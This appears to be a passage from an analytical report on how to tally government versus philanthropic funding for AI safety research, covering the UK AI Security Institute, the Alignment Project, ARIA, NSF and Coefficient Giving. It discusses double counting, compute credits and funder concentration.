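Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is an easy case because both amounts are known. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the planned $20 million, so the ledger should list $15 million under NSF and $5 million under Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of every award, about $4.5 million of the programme's $6 million for 2025 was public money. The other $1.5 million shouldn't go into a 2025 table of donors' new grants, because Open Philanthropy promised it in an earlier year.

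Private grants to universities can also be miscounted as public money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, set up an AI Safety Fund in late 2023. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, AI developers and philanthropic partners together provided over $10 million. The recipients include the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto. Without a split between the developers' and philanthropists' contributions, the fund is best listed separately as mixed private money.

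### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much harder to divide because it has 16 funders. The UK AI Security Institute leads the project, and the other funders include governments, companies, foundations and investors. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million, six new partners and the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications.

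The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. One goes to LawZero, a non-profit that is designing an AI system to be safe from the start. Another pays economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere to study how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI. All of this work belongs in the strict count because of the programme's aim, including projects whose abstracts are mostly mathematics or economics.

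OpenAI is the only partner with a published share of the £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts it at £5.6 million, while OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports $7.5 million. These are the same payment at an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant and is also listed as a partner, so someone adding up funding could count the money three times, under OpenAI, under Renaissance Philanthropy and in the project's total.

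| Payer | Share of the £27 million | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Company funding |
| UK AI Security Institute, UKRI, ARIA | Not published | Already in their own budgets |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Perhaps £0.5 million | Already in the Canadian institute's budget |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Not published | Already in its own budget |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Not published | Philanthropic total, unless already there |
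| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | Not published | Company funding, with any credits listed separately |
| Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Not published | Separately, if they invest rather than give |

The Canadian estimate assumes that the $1 million Brooks reported from CIFAR is in Canadian dollars and belongs to this project. *The Alignment Project*, the government's original listing, names the Canadian institute but not CIFAR, which is consistent with CIFAR passing on the institute's money.

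OpenAI's share alone makes at least 21% of the project's funding private, so governments provided at most £21.4 million. They may have provided far less, because the original backers also included companies and foundations. Calling the project "£27 million of UK government funding" is therefore wrong, even though a UK government body runs it.

A total that includes the institutes, ARIA and UKRI already counts the public part of the £27 million. Only the private shares are left to add, and some of those may already be in the philanthropic total. Adding the whole £27 million to the UK institute's £66 million budget would count the institute's own contribution twice and present OpenAI's money as public.

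Entering a fund's launch and its awards in different years can also cause double counting. Entering £15 million for the launch in 2025 and £27 million for the awards in 2026 gives £42 million, which counts the first £15 million twice. Nor can the £27 million be assumed to recur every year. The February announcement promised a second round that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

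### Donated computing

According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the Alignment Project's original package included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits as well as grants. It isn't clear whether the £27 million includes any credits, so it is safest to leave the £5 million out of the cash total and list it in a separate column.

It makes sense to keep computing credits separate from cash. Their stated value is usually the price a customer would pay, which may be well above what the computing costs the company, and an "up to" figure gives only the maximum. Recipients also can't pay salaries with credits and might not use them all before they expire.

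Model credits can be large enough to change who appears to be paying for a project. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, has £100 million of public money, according to HM Treasury. Counting its model credits, worth up to £200 million, could triple the lab's apparent budget and make OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be its main funders. AI safety programmes could easily receive credits on a similar scale.

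### Grants inside larger budgets

The UK institute's budget also already includes its other grants, including the 20 Systemic Safety Grants listed on its grants page, so they add nothing to the total.

UKRI's budget is harder to separate. DSIT notes in its research plans that UKRI's allocation includes work UKRI does for the department, but not programmes it runs for other departments. A scheme the institute and UKRI run together could therefore be in either budget or partly in both, and the institute's move to the Cabinet Office may change where new schemes appear. Matching individual awards is safer than subtracting one budget from the other.

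The largest possible double count comes from the EU. The same DSIT table lists £2,736 million for the UK's contribution to EU programmes in 2025/26, over 40 times the AI Security Institute's budget. That sum covers Horizon Europe, the Copernicus satellite programme and the underwriting scheme for British researchers in EU projects.

The European Commission combines the UK's Horizon payment with other countries' money and awards grants from the total. If the UK paid in £100 and the Commission gave £90 to AI safety researchers, adding the two would give £190, although only £90 reached the researchers. The simplest rule is to attribute the grants to the Commission and count the UK's payment as zero. Grants from the underwriting scheme still count under UKRI because that money did not pass through the Commission.

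Someone who wants to know which taxpayers ultimately paid can instead divide each EU grant among the contributing countries, but then has to remove the Commission's own row to avoid counting the money twice.

### Testing the claim that governments overtook philanthropy

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a July 2026 dataset, is the best-known attempt to combine public and private money in one total. It concludes that "government money quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". The dataset has $763.6 million in itemised grants, meaning amounts entered individually. Eight of its funders are public.

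| Public funder | Amount | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159.0 million | The £100 million announced in 2023 and the £27 million Alignment Project |
| ARIA | $74.0 million | The full £59 million budget for Safeguarded AI |
| Canadian institute | $36.5 million | C$50 million over five years |
| NSF | $20.0 million | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
| Australian institute | $19.7 million | A$29.9 million over four years |
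| US institute at NIST | $10.0 million | One year |
| DARPA | $10.0 million | GARD in fiscal 2024 |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | The €9.08 million for outside technical help |
| **Total** | **$339.0 million** | |

Governments therefore account for $339.0 million of the $763.6 million total, or 44%. Of the other $424.6 million, the dataset lists $9.2 million as corporate, and the rest comes from philanthropy. On these figures, cumulative government funding has not overtaken philanthropic funding.

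Open Philanthropy's itemised grants in the dataset come to $176.8 million, but its yearly totals add up to $304.5 million. The two figures overlap, so a compiler has to replace the first with the second instead of adding them.

| | With itemised grants | With yearly totals |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $176.8 million | $304.5 million |
| Other private funders | $247.8 million | $247.8 million |
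| Governments | $339.0 million | $339.0 million |
| Total | $763.6 million | $891.3 million |
| Open Philanthropy's share without governments | 42% | 55% |
| Open Philanthropy's share with governments | 23% | 34% |
| Governments' share | 44% | 38% |

The 42% share is $176.8 million divided by the $424.6 million of private money, and the 23% share is the same amount divided by $763.6 million. In both columns, the governments combined gave more than Open Philanthropy alone. That is a much weaker claim than saying they overtook philanthropy as a whole, and the dataset's author sometimes switches between the two claims.

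Removing private money from the public entries lowers the public total slightly, to $327 million, or 43% of the original total. OpenAI's part of the Alignment Project is $7 million at the dataset's exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound, and Open Philanthropy's part of the NSF programme is $5 million. The author flags both overlaps but still includes them in the public total.

### The claim in recent years

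The claim is better supported if it refers only to recent years. The dataset has about $577 million of itemised grants from 2022 to mid-2026, including all $339 million of the public money, so the governments' share for that period is 59%.

It also holds for 2023 if government funding counts toward the year it was announced, because the UK's £100 million alone exceeded what McAleese counted from the three main donors.

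But if the £100 million was spread evenly over two financial years, only nine months' worth, £37.5 million or about $47 million, fell in 2023. The first NSF projects had barely started, so by this measure philanthropy was still well ahead that year. The same calculation for 2024 gives roughly $90 million for the governments in the dataset, about half of the $189 million of philanthropy in the reader's table under McAleese's post.

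The dataset lacks most of what Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, gave in 2025. Its author believed that Coefficient Giving had published no AI total for that year, but the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety. Adding this amount raises the total for private grants since 2022 from $238 million to $395 million, more than the governments' $339 million. For 2024, the letter reports $46 million, while the dataset has about $28 million.

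Governments may well have promised more than philanthropists for a short time after 2023, mainly because the UK announced a large sum all at once. The evidence that governments have spent more is much weaker.

The UK entry also has a serious gap, because it includes the £100 million announcement but none of the budgets that followed, such as the £66 million for 2025/26. The author noted an annual budget of about £50 million but left it out of the sum. Several other entries overcount, because they include money for years that haven't happened yet. The next table replaces four entries with budgets or spending up to about June 2026, at the dataset's exchange rates.

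| Entry | In the dataset | Up to mid-2026 | Basis of the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159.0 million | $226.3 million | £100 million, then £66 million, then a quarter of £60 million |
| ARIA | $74.0 million | $21.1 million | £16.9 million spent by March 2026 |
| Canadian institute | $36.5 million | $16.4 million | C$10 million a year from April 2024 |
| Australian institute | $19.7 million | $2.5 million | Six months of a four-year budget |
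| The other four | $49.8 million | $49.8 million | Unchanged |
| **Total** | **$339.0 million** | **$316.1 million** | |

The errors nearly cancel out, so the dataset's public total is reasonable despite the problems with its parts. However, the UK's two bodies provide 78% of the revised total, compared with 69% in the dataset. Half a dozen governments do fund the field, as the author says, but most of the money comes from the UK.

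### Public money in 2025

2025 is the latest year with adequate data on both public and donor funding. The donors' figures for 2026 are still forecasts, and the UK has not said when it will spend its extra £120 million. The public funding figures below come from the earlier sections, converted at $1.35 to the pound and about $1.13 to the euro.

| Public funder | Strict count | Middle count | Broad count |
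|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $84 million | $84 million | $84 million |
| ARIA | $16 million | $16 million | $16 million |
| US CAISI, at most | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Canadian institute | $7 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| NSF | Under $1 million | $27 million | $43 million |
| UKRI programmes | Little or none | $2 million | $13 million |
| EU, for ELSA only | Little or none | $1 million | $2 million |
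| **Total** | **$117 million** | **$147 million** | **$175 million** |

The UK institute's figure is a quarter of an estimated £50 million for 2024/25 plus three quarters of the £66 million for 2025/26, which comes to £62 million. The US figure assumes that the limit was the same in fiscal 2025 as in fiscal 2026. NSF's middle and broad figures are the estimates based on the FAS study, and the broad figure is the midpoint of the estimated range. The table doesn't add Safe Learning-Enabled Systems to these figures because that would count it twice.

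These totals are best read as minimums, particularly in the last two columns, because they leave out the institutes in Japan and Korea, DARPA's current programmes, ordinary UKRI research grants, and nearly all EU grants apart from ELSA. The strict count probably omits less, because few of the omitted programmes are aimed at severe risks from advanced AI.

### Philanthropic money in 2025

There are two usable figures for Coefficient Giving. The $157 million in its letter covers technical research, while the $400 million in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is the sum of its public grants for all AI safety work, including policy and training. The organisation's total of over $1 billion is too broad to use here because it also covers causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

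The two figures are hard to reconcile. The letter mentions more than 200 technical grants, and the *Bulletin* counts 226 public grants of all kinds. If all the technical grants were public, no more than 25 others would account for the remaining $243 million, an average of nearly $10 million each. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Coefficient Giving hasn't published some of the technical grants, in which case $400 million is too low.

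The other donors in the *Bulletin* gave about $148 million. This total counts the $29 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that went to AI, instead of the fund's full $35 million. The largest of these donors is Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, with $60 million. A Longview fund's post, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, reports "over $50 million" for catastrophic and existential risks in general, so some of Longview's money may not be for AI.

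Some donors also give through others. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund, a platform for funding projects. The *Bulletin*'s compiler thinks the resulting double counts are too small to change the overall picture. Removing them would require a list of individual grants, and would slightly raise Coefficient Giving's share if they were all in the other donors' rows.

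| 2025 | Without governments | Strict count | Middle count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | $0 | $117 million | $147 million | $175 million |
| Philanthropic money, with Coefficient Giving at $400 million | $548 million | $548 million | $548 million | $548 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 73% | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| Governments' share | 0% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Philanthropic money, with Coefficient Giving at $157 million | $305 million | $305 million | $305 million | $305 million |
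| Coefficient Giving's share | 51% | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| Governments' share | 0% | 28% | 33% | 36% |

The $548 million comes from donors that focus on severe risks, so it is closest to a strict count. A full broad count would add foundations that fund work on fairness or privacy, which the *Bulletin* doesn't cover. This makes the strict column the fairest comparison, and Coefficient Giving provides 60% of the money in it. To match the philanthropists, governments would have needed to spend another $431 million, about the cost of five more institutes the size of the UK's.

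The lower rows compare Coefficient Giving's technical grants with all of the other donors' grants, which understates its share. If the other donors spent the same 39% on technical work, their technical grants came to about $58 million, and Coefficient Giving's share rises to 47% in the strict count and 40% in the broad one. Governments still rank second to philanthropy in both counts, though the gap is fairly narrow in the broad one, with $175 million from governments and $215 million from philanthropy.

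Timing could narrow the gap further. Coefficient Giving's $157 million is the total for grants made in 2025, some of which probably fund several years of work. If half of each year's grants paid for work in the same year and half for work in the next, the 2025 figure would be half of that $157 million plus half of the $46 million granted in 2024, or about $102 million. The UK institute and ARIA together provided about $100 million in the strict count, so under that assumption the British government funded about as much AI safety work as Coefficient Giving's technical programme.

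That position may not last. The *Bulletin*'s compiler expects philanthropy to grow sharply in 2026, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $780 million from the others. These forecasts are shaky. The $350 million for Longview comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year, and Coefficient Giving warned in a March letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically. But even if Coefficient Giving stayed at $400 million, strict public spending of $150 million would be only 11% of the total if the others met their forecasts.

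### Is a state one funder or several?

The AI Security Institute, ARIA and UKRI all depended on the same department for their money in 2025, so a single spending review could cut all three. ARIA and UKRI have no more control than the institute does over how much the Treasury provides. Someone worried about a sudden loss of funding should therefore treat the three as one funder.

However, ARIA, UKRI and the institute decide separately what to fund. ARIA's programme directors choose unusual projects with little outside review, UKRI relies largely on expert panels, and the institute pays for work that helps it test and control advanced models. A researcher rejected by one can still apply to the others. Anyone counting the independent judgements that shape the field would therefore treat them as three funders.

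The same choice arises with donors. Coefficient Giving makes the decisions, but more than $200 million of the over $1 billion it directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures. If a fifth of its AI money also came from other donors, Good Ventures provided $320 million, or 48% of the strict total, compared with 60% for Coefficient Giving. Grouping British agencies by their shared source of money but Coefficient Giving's donors by their shared staff would be inconsistent.

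A measure of concentration shows how much the choice matters. One option is the effective number of funders, which is the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration:

effective number = (total money)² ÷ (sum of each funder's money squared)

The effective number of funders for 2025 is 1.8 counting only philanthropists. Adding public money under the strict count raises it to 2.6 if every agency is separate, or 2.5 if the UK institute and ARIA are treated as one funder. The choice of how to group the British agencies hardly affects the result because Coefficient Giving's $400 million is much larger than any other amount.

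Whether to count a government's agencies as one funder matters more for smaller comparisons. The UK institute provides 13% of the strict total alone and 15% with ARIA. In the broad count, the institute provides $84 million and the three British bodies together provide $113 million. A compiler can avoid the dispute by listing agencies separately and giving a subtotal for each government.

### Money that non-profits cannot apply for

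A lower share for Coefficient Giving doesn't necessarily make any non-profit less dependent on it. Most of the UK institute's budget pays for its own staff, computing and contractors, and outside organisations can't apply for that money.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has grants from both Coefficient Giving and ARIA. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also helped Redwood get started, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The ARIA grant is almost £500,000, less than 2% of the Coefficient Giving grant.

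Counting only the public money that non-profits could apply for gives a very different result. In 2025, it included at most about $28 million in the strict count:

- ARIA's $16 million
- the £5 million Challenge Fund
- the £4 million round of Systemic Safety Grants
- NSF's small strict amount

That would reduce Coefficient Giving's share from 73% to 69%, while counting the institutes' full budgets reduces it to 60%. The $28 million is a high estimate because some of the grants cover more than one year, and universities and companies also compete for them.

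The terms of public grants also limit how far they can replace a donor. The Challenge Fund asks for research that wouldn't happen without its money, so a non-profit can't easily use it to cover work that Coefficient Giving already supports. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. A small organisation needs other money to pay its staff in the meantime. The Alignment Project has a higher limit of £1 million, and non-profits can win its grants, as LawZero did, but these grants are still project funding.

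There is a reasonable case for counting the institutes' internal spending anyway. If a government tests the latest models, donors don't have to pay non-profits to do all of that testing. The institute can also continue the work if a donor changes its priorities. The field then depends less on philanthropy, even if each non-profit's accounts look the same.

Some government institutes, in turn, depend partly on training that donors paid for. Coefficient Giving funded the early work of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and reports in its letter that former participants make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of these institutes. The institutes can also hire people whom non-profits want to keep, which could hurt those organisations while increasing the total amount of research.

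The source of the donors' money is another reason to keep this distinction. Stan reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. A fall in valuations could reduce donations to several non-profits at once.

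A government institute's budget depends less directly on share prices, so the institute could keep testing models after a fall in the market. It could replace the money a non-profit lost from its main donor only if it also had a large enough grant programme. A table showing the field's dependence on one donor should therefore include the institutes' full budgets, while a table showing the non-profits' dependence should include only the institute grants that non-profits can win.
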